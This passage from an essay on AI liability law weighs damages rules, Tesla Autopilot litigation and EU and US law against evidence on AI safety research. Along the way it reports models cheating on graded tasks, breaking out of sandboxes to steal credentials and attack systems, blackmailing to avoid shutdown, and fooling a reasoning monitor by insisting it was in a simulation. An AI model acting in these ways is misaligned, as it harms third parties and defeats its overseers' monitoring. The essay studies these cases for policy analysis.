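Boun My and colleagues conclude that producers should remain liable, especially for fully autonomous products, because this gives consumers confidence in the technology. But in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, manufacturer liability could slow adoption because the manufacturer raises its price. Both effects probably occur in real markets, and which is larger would depend on how much buyers worry about being held responsible and how much the price rises.

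The experiment supports the assumption that liability changes the behaviour of people who develop AI, at least when they know the rule and face its consequences quickly. Research at an AI company fits these conditions much less well. Participants in the experiment choose from a few options with known effects, while a researcher may work for years on a project that finds nothing.

Laboratory experiments are also well suited to testing the idea that people ignore harm they cannot pay for. An experimenter can limit what the injurer may lose, then increase the harm to another participant beyond that limit. A purely selfish injurer would spend no more on safety as the harm grew, so any extra spending would measure a dislike of hurting others, which the van model leaves out. Even a clear result might not apply to companies, because a student deciding alone may feel more responsible for a victim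 in the next room than a company's board feels for strangers.

### Rare disasters and targeted research

Apart from the study of CT scanner patents, none of these studies distinguishes precautions that lower every risk from precautions that lower only the worst one. That distinction is important to Chen and Hua's results. Suppose a state introduced damages of ten times the harm and economists then measured van accidents. If developers responded by fitting the wasteful padding, ordinary losses would fall by half and the policy would look successful, even though the risk of a disaster would be unchanged.

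Counting disasters instead would take far too long. Suppose 100 developers each ran 10,000 vans, and each van had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a fleet-wide disaster. Over ten years there would be about ten disasters. If a new liability rule then halved the risk, there would be about five in the next ten years. But even if the rule did nothing, there would be about a one-in-six chance of at least five fewer disasters in the second decade than in the first. After 20 years and about $150 billion of harm, economists still couldn't be confident that the rule had worked.

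The liability changes economists have studied also differ from the one Chen and Hua propose. The *Bestfoods* decision reduced the amount that victims could collect, the Texas law increased it, and the malpractice caps lowered damages. None of them made firms pay several times the harm they had caused. The closest evidence on very heavy liability is Viscusi and Moore's finding that research falls when liability costs are very high. That finding doesn't show whether firms gave up useful research or stopped developing products that were too dangerous to sell.

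## Whether AI developers' safety research is general or targeted

AI researchers can test whether a precaution is general or targeted more directly than economists can with industry data, because they can change a model's training and measure several kinds of failure before and after. Liability can be useful even if ordinary and extreme risk don't fall by the same percentage. In the van example, it was enough for a programme that halved the risk of disaster to prevent about 15% of ordinary losses.

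Extreme risk is hard to measure, so researchers have to rely on proxies, such as how often a model attacks outside computers in a simulation or how well it answers questions about dangerous biology. A proxy might fall by half while the actual risk falls by only a tenth. Experiments can show whether different kinds of misbehaviour rise and fall together, but the balance between general and targeted research in AI remains uncertain.

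### Small faults that spread

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, which suggests a common cause. OpenAI further trained its GPT-4o model on incorrect car maintenance advice, and the model's suggestions to a user then included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. OpenAI found the same effect in other subjects and linked it to a pattern in the model's internal computations, which it calls a "misaligned persona". If one pattern produces both bad car advice and criminal suggestions, research on suppressing it would be general.

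Developers don't normally train models on bad advice, but they can reward cheating by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Sometimes a model can score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it can write a program that just returns the number the test requires.

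Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied what else a model learns when it cheats. They trained a large version of Anthropic's AI model Claude on 80 real training environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its closed computing environment, stole login credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations.

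This is fairly strong evidence that an everyday fault and a much more dangerous one can have the same source. But the model appeared to behave as its developers intended when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Preventing reward hacking might therefore do a lot to prevent disasters that come from chasing a score but very little to prevent others.

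Experiments on other models have given weaker results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used openly available models to try to reproduce an earlier Anthropic experiment. The models consistently learned to cheat, but this did not consistently lead to broader misbehaviour.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a 2026 commentary, discusses a possible explanation from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who separates reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex is something a model does without working through the consequences, such as writing in a clickbait style, and it carries over from training to ordinary use. A break-in requires a long plan that serves a goal, and Nostalgebraist suspects that such behaviour stays within graded tasks. On this account, many ordinary losses, such as those from a confident wrong answer, would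 come from reflexes, and fixing those reflexes would do little to prevent a break-in. The idea comes mostly from everyday experience with AI models, so it deserves less weight than the experiments.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewards

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

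change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of its attempts, and that shortcuts succeed 80% of the time and honest attempts 50% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, shortcuts rise to about 15% of attempts after one round. If half of the shortcuts but only 5% of the honest attempts are reckless, for example because the model ignores a warning, reckless attempts rise from 9.5% to 11.8% of the total, although training did not reward recklessness itself. Removing the reward for shortcuts would stop both from rising, so research on how to remove it would be general.

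This approach cannot correct every fault. According to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait cannot become more or less common if it never appears in the model's attempts. Suppose the van's software would behave dangerously only if thousands of vans lost contact with the developer at once. If that situation never occurs in training, rewarding good driving will not correct the fault. Researchers would have to create the situation on purpose, which would be targeted research.

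More varied training might also make a common cause more likely. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, suggests that variety favours reward-seeking, where the AI works out what will earn a high score, because this helps with every graded task, while a trick for one coding test is useless elsewhere. In that case, a developer that corrected each trick separately would leave the underlying cause in place.

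Real training may have this effect in some models but not others. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect.

### Training for good behaviour

If bad behaviour can spread from one subject to others, good behaviour might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. On 44 of 53 tests of safety and good behaviour, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly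 worse on three.

In another experiment, the conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

The table shows some of the scores. The last column treats 1 as a perfect score and gives the percentage of the remaining gap that the training closed.

| Test | Subjects of the extra training | Ordinary training | With extra training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
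| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | Health only | 0.136 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | Health only | 0.595 | 0.663 | 17% |
| General misalignment | Health only | 0.840 | 0.877 | 23% (not statistically significant) |
| Mental health, first test | Many | 0.385 | 0.479 | 15% |
| Mental health, second test | Many | 0.463 | 0.519 | 10% |
| Avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance | Many | 0.825 | 1.000 | 100% |

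The percentages differ a lot, so this training does not meet the equal-percentage condition exactly. But bad mental health advice is an ordinary harm, and cheating is one of the behaviours that developed into attacks in Qi and colleagues' experiment. The ratio of 10% to 31% is about one to three, slightly better than the ratio at which a damages rule started to work for the van. The comparison is only rough, because the figures come from different training runs and cheating on code is a distant proxy for a disaster.

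Training the model to be more helpful did not produce the gains on its own. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded only helpfulness and following instructions, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten safety and health tests in the comparison. Customers already pay for helpfulness, so this result suggests a developer cannot rely on ordinary product improvement to make its models safe.

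An OpenAI model that ranks well on one safety test is also only slightly more likely to rank well on another. The average rank correlation between tests is 0.107, where zero means no relationship and one means that two tests rank the models in the same order. The relationship is stronger than chance would produce, so some common cause probably exists, but most of the variation has other sources.

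Whether a safety result is general can depend on how developers train the model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on good responses to very similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons, misconduct fell to 3%.

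Anthropic obtained the same improvement by training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas. These conversations looked nothing like the blackmail test, yet training on them also improved behaviour on a broader assessment. Training on prompts close to the test lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve results on the broader assessment. A developer that wanted only to pass a known test could therefore choose the narrower training, which is much like the van's padding.

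The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports similar results from a team led by Chloe Li, which trained models on documents explaining their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour. Harmful conduct in shutdown scenarios fell from 54% to 7% for one model and from 68% to 5% for another. The team studied only one form of misbehaviour and didn't test whether the improvement would last through later reinforcement learning.

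### Break-ins during safety tests

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Later Claude models nevertheless broke into real computer systems during pre-release cybersecurity exercises, where Anthropic investigated four incidents. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

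In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

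Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning about the evidence. It had already seen milder forms of both. In a simulated business, for example, another Claude model had justified taking part in price-fixing after describing it as unethical. A company might well be able to pay for the harm from price-fixing, and the resemblance between that case and the incidents suggests a common cause. But Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, and the same kind of behaviour can have different causes.

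In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, a fall of roughly 60% in a proxy for extreme risk. Before doing anything harmful, the newer models wrote, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might take such actions less often on the real internet. Anthropic also found that adding more training environments designed to improve behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

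Other precautions would have prevented the incidents without improving the models. Anthropic believes none would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. Its software for detecting cyberattacks, which was switched off for the exercises, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. These precautions are targeted because neither would correct a wrong answer about medicine or a faulty spreadsheet.

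A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the model it watches. One that read the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the claim that everything was simulated misled it too. Less biased reasoning would therefore make the model safer and this monitor more reliable, so research on reducing that bias could be worth more than either benefit alone suggests.

### Safeguards against one danger

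Some safeguards are targeted by design. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop language models from learning facts that might help someone make a biological weapon. They removed documents on certain biological topics from the training data, then trained models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training did. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with further training.

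This is close to the pure case in Chen and Hua's negative result. The filter lowered a proxy for one extreme risk, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would prevent everyday mistakes.

But the filter is also very cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A developer that bears only a tenth of the cost of a disaster will still adopt a targeted safeguard whose value to society is more than ten times its cost. So liability could be enough to bring about some targeted precautions, even though it fails for the van's $1,500 shutdown system.

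The computing bill doesn't include the value of the abilities a model loses when data is filtered out of its training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses ESM3-open, an AI model of proteins whose developers left many viral proteins out of its training data. The model became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse for other proteins. Vaccine researchers may need the predictions about viral proteins. A developer that sold such a model would lose some customers, while most of the benefit of a safer model would go to people who don't buy it.

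### Cheating rates across developers

If safety research were mostly general, a developer whose models did well on one kind of safety test would tend to do well on others. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that allows some comparisons. Its premise is close to the idea of general research because, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan expects cheating on minor tasks to signal worse behaviour at higher stakes.

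iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, cheating rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates are achievable, though even 0.8% would mean eight cases for every 1,000 opportunities.

The order changes for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with successful attacks in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the top seven places for cheating. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's on prompt injection, so the two rankings are somewhat related, but the best models in one were not the best in the other. iAfrica also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological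 misuse weaken under sustained pressure. These results do not show how the ranking would look for actual disasters.

Cheating rates are also an imperfect guide to how risk changes over time. AISI found that all the advanced models it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity exercises. It uses an AI monitor to find cases where a model breaks the rules or goes outside the permitted targets, and treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays the same, because more capable models could cause more harm and be harder to catch.

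This would complicate a damages multiple. If a more capable model doubled the van's probability of a disaster and left ordinary losses unchanged, the right multiple would rise from 10 to 19. A court that kept using 10 would set damages too low, and no one could see the problem in the accident records.

### What developers publish and what people sue them for

Publications give some indication of what developers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing models before release.

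Only 4% of the companies' papers, compared with 6% of the universities', dealt with what Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk uses and harms after release, such as medical advice, misinformation and copyright violations. The next table shows the number of papers in three areas alongside the legal problems that Strauss and colleagues mention. The counts credit each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

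| Area | Company papers | University papers | Legal problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | Nearly 30 lawsuits against AI developers |
| Persuasion, flattery and related behaviour | 6 | 16 | Lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | Liability for false statements in legal documents |

On these numbers, published research has not closely followed the harms that lead to lawsuits. None of the papers on persuasion and related behaviour covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, which were central to the Character.AI cases. This counts against the assumption that liability directs research, but not very strongly. Character.AI was not among the five companies, so its research would not appear in the table. A company can also settle a copyright dispute by paying for a licence, which needs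 no research. The data end in March 2025, when many of the lawsuits were still new.

OpenAI has since tested its models for emotional reliance and bad mental health advice (Jagadeesh et al.). Lawsuits may have prompted this testing, but publicity or concern for users could explain it equally well.

The emphasis on alignment is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, in which a judgment-proof company disregards most of the harm from a disaster. Strauss and colleagues suggest that both commercial incentives and concern about human extinction have influenced the companies' priorities. Alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful, so if the same work also lowers extreme risk, companies have a reason to do it regardless of the law. But much of this research may mainly make products more useful, and Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment suggests that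 rewarding helpfulness alone does little for safety.

Counts of papers are a poor measure of spending, because a short note on copyright counts the same as a paper that required training a large model. Some papers report the resources a safety measure used, such as 5% of the reinforcement learning data in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment and less than 1% of the training compute for O'Brien and colleagues' filter. These figures cover only applying an existing method, and leave out the salaries and failed experiments that went into finding it.

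Companies may also study harms without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues argue that keeping data about harm private is a rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. For example, an injured user's lawyer could use a company's paper on addictive chatbots as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Heavier liability could therefore increase safety research but leave less of it for other developers to read and copy.

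## Damages above actual harm: what the law allows

The van developer pays for all the harm it causes only if it owes $1 million for hitting a cyclist whose injuries cost $100,000. US courts already award the $100,000 as compensation. The other $900,000 would have to be punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Courts award these only for certain kinds of conduct, and the Constitution limits the amount.

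### A price or a punishment

A victim who wants punitive damages usually has to prove malice or recklessness. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that victims are unlikely to be able to prove this in most cases of AI harm. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Its courts regard punitive awards in product cases as "all but eliminated", according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026).

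In Chen and Hua's theory, the extra damages are closer to a price. A van developer that has done all the worthwhile research has some remaining chance of causing a disaster, so it should still pay $1 million per cyclist. But a court would consider the company careful and award only $100,000.

Punishing only reckless developers might still get the research done. If courts treated skipping the research as reckless, a developer would owe $1 million per accident without it and $100,000 with it, so it would do the research. But it would use the AI too much, because it would pay only $100,000 per accident. Courts would also have to know which research was worthwhile, the usual difficulty with negligence.

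Strict liability settles only whether the developer owes compensation, so punitive damages still require malice. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, an activity that is uncommon and can endanger others even when people are careful. Training the most advanced models may fit that description, but driverless vans would become common if they succeeded. Weil argues that state courts and legislatures both have the power to allow punitive damages without proof of malice.

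### The single-digit guideline

The leading case on the size of punitive damages is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm refused a $50,000 settlement of two claims against a customer, lost at trial, and at first refused to pay the part of the judgment above the policy limit. The customer sued for bad faith, and Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation.

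The Supreme Court overturned the award. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how the award compares with both the actual or potential harm to the victim and the civil penalties for similar conduct. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. When compensation is substantial, the limit might be one to one.

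A nine-to-one ratio is therefore possible but hard to get. In a 2022 racial discrimination case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Tesla's request for a one-to-one ratio and allowed $13.5 million in punitive damages on $1.5 million in compensation, the ratio the van example needs. The plaintiff's lawyer told Fortune (2022) that this was the highest ratio the judge thought the Constitution allowed. A second jury later reconsidered the damages.

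The next table applies different limits to the van developer with the $2,000 general research programme.

| Limit on punitive damages | Total damages for a $100,000 injury | Developer's choice | Social value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | $100,000 | AI without research | −$8,000 |
| Equal to compensation | $200,000 | AI without research | −$8,000 |
| Three times compensation | $400,000 | AI with research | −$4,500 |
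| Nine times compensation | $1 million | AI with research | −$4,500 |

The single-digit guideline allows high enough damages in this example, but a one-to-one limit would not. Which limit applies depends largely on whether judges consider $100,000 substantial.

The guideline is a much bigger obstacle if the disaster is larger. If the disaster would do $100 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, the right damages are $10 million per cyclist, a hundred times the injury. With a nine-to-one limit, the developer would still do the research and deploy the AI, for a social value of −$49,500 per van per year, compared with −$5,000 for keeping the human driver. Damages of 12 times the injury would be enough to stop this deployment, and a court might allow them. But if the AI were worth $20,000 a year to each user instead of $3,000, stopping deployment would take damages of more than 45 times the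 injury.

The Court was also unreceptive to the economic argument for a high multiple. The Utah court had reasoned that State Farm would be punished in only one case in 50,000, which is the multiplier principle in its simplest form. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

### Harm to people outside the case

The purpose of the extra $900,000 also raises a legal problem. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in Oregon. The cyclist's extra $900,000 would reflect harm to other people in a future disaster, so the same rule probably bars it.

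One of the Court's reasons was that a company can't defend itself against the claims of absent victims. This reason is weaker here, because the van developer could bring its own experts to dispute the risk of a disaster. Another was that the jury would have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly they were hurt, and this concern is stronger when the disaster has not happened.

A jury may still consider danger to the public when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was. The cyclist's lawyer could cite the disaster risk to argue for a large award, but the jury could not calculate the award from it. Such awards might deter recklessness in general, but a developer would have little reason to expect that halving the risk would halve the punitive damages.

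The U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993) is more favourable to counting harm that never occurred. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, more than 500 times as much, partly because TXO's fraudulent scheme had put millions of dollars at stake. But in *Philip Morris* the Court explained that potential harm means harm to the plaintiff. On this reading, a cyclist with a broken leg could argue that the van might have killed them, but not that the rest of the fleet might have hit thousands of other people.

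### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 the driver of a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through a Florida intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV that two people were standing beside, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and that the trial judge upheld the verdict.

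Tesla has appealed, and the punitive award is far from secure. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the victims' side argued in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, cites a 2025 Florida decision that refused punitive damages in a similar case because Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards.

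One dispute in the appeal, over how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, matters for any product that shares control with a person. For awards of this size, the cap is generally three times compensation. The trial judge compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the victims' whole loss, while the Chamber would compare it only with Tesla's share of that loss.

| Compensation used for the comparison | Amount | Ratio of the $200 million to it | Most that a threefold cap would allow |
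|---|---|---|---|
| The victims' whole loss | $129 million | 1.6 | $387 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million | 4.7 | $127.7 million |

Suppose the van's developer was 33% responsible for the cyclist's $100,000 injury and the user was 67% responsible. If damages above the actual harm are capped at three times the whole loss, together they could owe up to $400,000. If the cap is three times the developer's share, they could owe only $199,000. The general research programme is worthwhile to them at $400,000 but not at $199,000. Sharing the blame for an ordinary accident with the user would thus remove most of the extra payment for disasters, even though the user can do nothing to prevent those disasters.

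The victims argued that the car should have had technology to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check drivers' attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was customary in 2019, and Florida judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product. A rule like this gives companies a reason to use existing safety technology, but much less reason to invent new technology.

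The Chamber also warns that Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance. In the van model, higher damages lead to less autonomy, but this is a loss only if the automated product is enough safer or more useful than the alternative to justify its risks. The Chamber assumes that it is. A company might also pay to avoid another verdict without changing its product. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since the trial.

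### Damages that follow the developer's risk

The $200 million included no charge for the risk of a much larger disaster. Weil's proposal would add one when a small accident suggests that a catastrophe could have happened.

In Weil's numerical example, the AI system that coerces patients into a clinical trial injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the harm they suffered.

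This is the right amount only if the injuries were certain when the developer deployed the system. If there was a one-in-ten chance of them, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil's general formula corrects for this by using the expected ordinary harm, but each patient would then receive $200 million, or 2,000 times the injury. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests measuring ordinary harm by what the system has actually done, which is reasonable for a fleet that has 100 accidents a year but not for a single clinical trial.

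Unlike a fixed multiple, the charge falls when the developer makes a disaster less likely, so the van developer gets the full reward for its shutdown research. Liability therefore fails for targeted research when courts can't observe extreme risk or the law doesn't let them charge for it.

A constitutional limit on the ratio can undo this advantage. In the example of the $100 billion disaster, the shutdown research would lower damages from $10 million per cyclist to about $5 million without a limit, and the developer would save $50,000 per van. With a nine-to-one limit, damages are $1 million both before and after the research, and the developer saves only $500 per van. The limit turns Weil's formula into a fixed multiple until the developer has cut the risk of disaster by about 91%, and only then would damages start to fall.

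The proposal also depends on a link between small accidents and large ones. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of further reducing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If padding is the cheapest way to prevent van collisions, injured cyclists get no punitive damages under this test, so there are none for the shutdown research to reduce. Weil's rule can reward research that has no effect on ordinary accidents, but only if some ordinary accidents share a cause with the disaster.

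### Unknown probabilities and disputed causes

Critics doubt that a court could estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the system failed.

This reply is only partly convincing. Weil's damages depend on the risk as it looked before the accident, so the jury can make only limited use of its later knowledge. A regulator can also work with a rougher estimate than a jury can. The shutdown research is worth its cost whenever the yearly chance of a disaster is above three in ten million, so a regulator could require it without deciding whether the chance is one in a million or one in 100,000. A jury would need to decide, because the right damages for those two figures differ by a factor of nine.

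Juries might also consistently set damages too high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites the economist Kip Viscusi on hindsight bias, which makes it hard for jurors to judge a risk as it looked before the accident. In the van example, setting damages too high was the less costly error.

Developers could dispute causation by blaming the user, as Tesla did, or by arguing that a precaution would not have prevented the injury. Under Weil's rule, they could also deny that the accident had anything to do with a possible catastrophe. That dispute would be expensive because it determines 90% of the award in the van example.

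Some harm falls outside any damages rule. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes its model, which helps foreign rivals catch up and so leads another American company to rush the release of a system that causes harm. No court would hold the first company responsible. Weil also accepts that American judgments may be unenforceable abroad, and that liability could stop working if governments nationalise AI.

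### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability. Product liability generally covers products that a company sells or distributes. Negligence can also cover a model that a developer uses only internally, fails to protect from theft, or releases for anyone to download. This is a strong argument for using negligence to address extreme risk, since a model could cause a disaster before its developer sold it.

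Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would discourage developers from offering models whose benefits go largely to other people. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly and still charge developers for the risk. In theory this gives developers better incentives regarding both benefits and risks, but it works only if the government pays the subsidies.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law would need two changes. First, it often gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, such as when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, so courts should require developers to take care not to release systems that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Second, when a model clearly malfunctions, a victim should be able to put the case to a jury without separate evidence of carelessness.

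The malfunction rule would bring negligence closer to strict liability for ordinary losses, because a victim would no longer have to show which research the developer had neglected. The rule would not raise damages above the actual harm. Weil objects that negligence requires developers only to follow established safety practices, so it does little to encourage them to discover new ones.

Ramakrishnan's most serious concern, which also applies to Weil's proposal, is that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own systems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the van has a flaw that creates a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster each year, and that without the flaw it has no disaster risk. A test would show whether the van has the flaw.

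| How the court treats a developer that has not tested | Damages per cyclist without the test | Average damages per cyclist with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes no disaster risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Assumes the average risk | $1 million | $1 million |

If the court assumes that an untested system is safe, the test raises average damages tenfold, so the developer has a reason to avoid testing. If the court assumes that an untested system carries the average risk, the test doesn't change average damages, and it gives the developer a chance to fix the flaw or withdraw the van. Weil's standard, what a reasonable developer knew or should have known, could support assuming the average risk. The malice requirement works against that assumption, since a company that never looked for a danger can more easily deny that it recklessly ignored one.

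Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that governments urgently need to regulate advanced AI in advance.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has made ordinary compensation easier to win but has not added damages above actual harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still show a defect, but a court can presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

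The 1985 directive let a member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect at as little as €70 million. A faulty update to a whole fleet would fit that description. With such a cap, the shutdown research would save the van developer about $40 a year instead of $500. The revised directive drops this option. It keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict it. That defence weakens the incentive to extend that knowledge.

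The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so those claims still depend on national law.

In the United States, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan. Courts have had few chances to develop it. A federal judge allowed a case over a teenager's use of Character.AI to proceed in 2025, but in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases. Other plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. Most of the chatbot cases concern harm to users, but one concerns the death of a bystander. It alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed.

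Legislators have mostly responded to ordinary harms. California has barred developers from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, and has let people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A Michigan bill would allow punitive damages when such chatbots harm children. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles. These measures could make ordinary losses more expensive for developers, but none of them ties damages to extreme risk.

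Other proposals would reduce liability. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek. In Congress, the RISE Act would protect developers who publish information about their AI systems from some lawsuits over errors the systems make when professionals use them.

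In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Frazier argues that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that relying on existing tort law is premature while norms for AI are still forming. The disadvantage to smaller developers is a good reason for a single national rule, but the argument about prematurity is less persuasive, because a developer chooses its research years before any trial and needs to know early what it will owe.

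Some writers, including Ramakrishnan, have suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for AI. It caps the liability of nuclear operators and requires them to insure up to the cap. Weil opposes this because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. A cap would weaken incentives most at companies rich enough to pay for much of a disaster. If the van developer could pay $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the shutdown research would save it $2,500, so it would spend the $1,500 to do it. With a $1 billion cap, the research would again save it only $500, so it would not do it.

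## Insurance and pooled liability: making extreme harm payable

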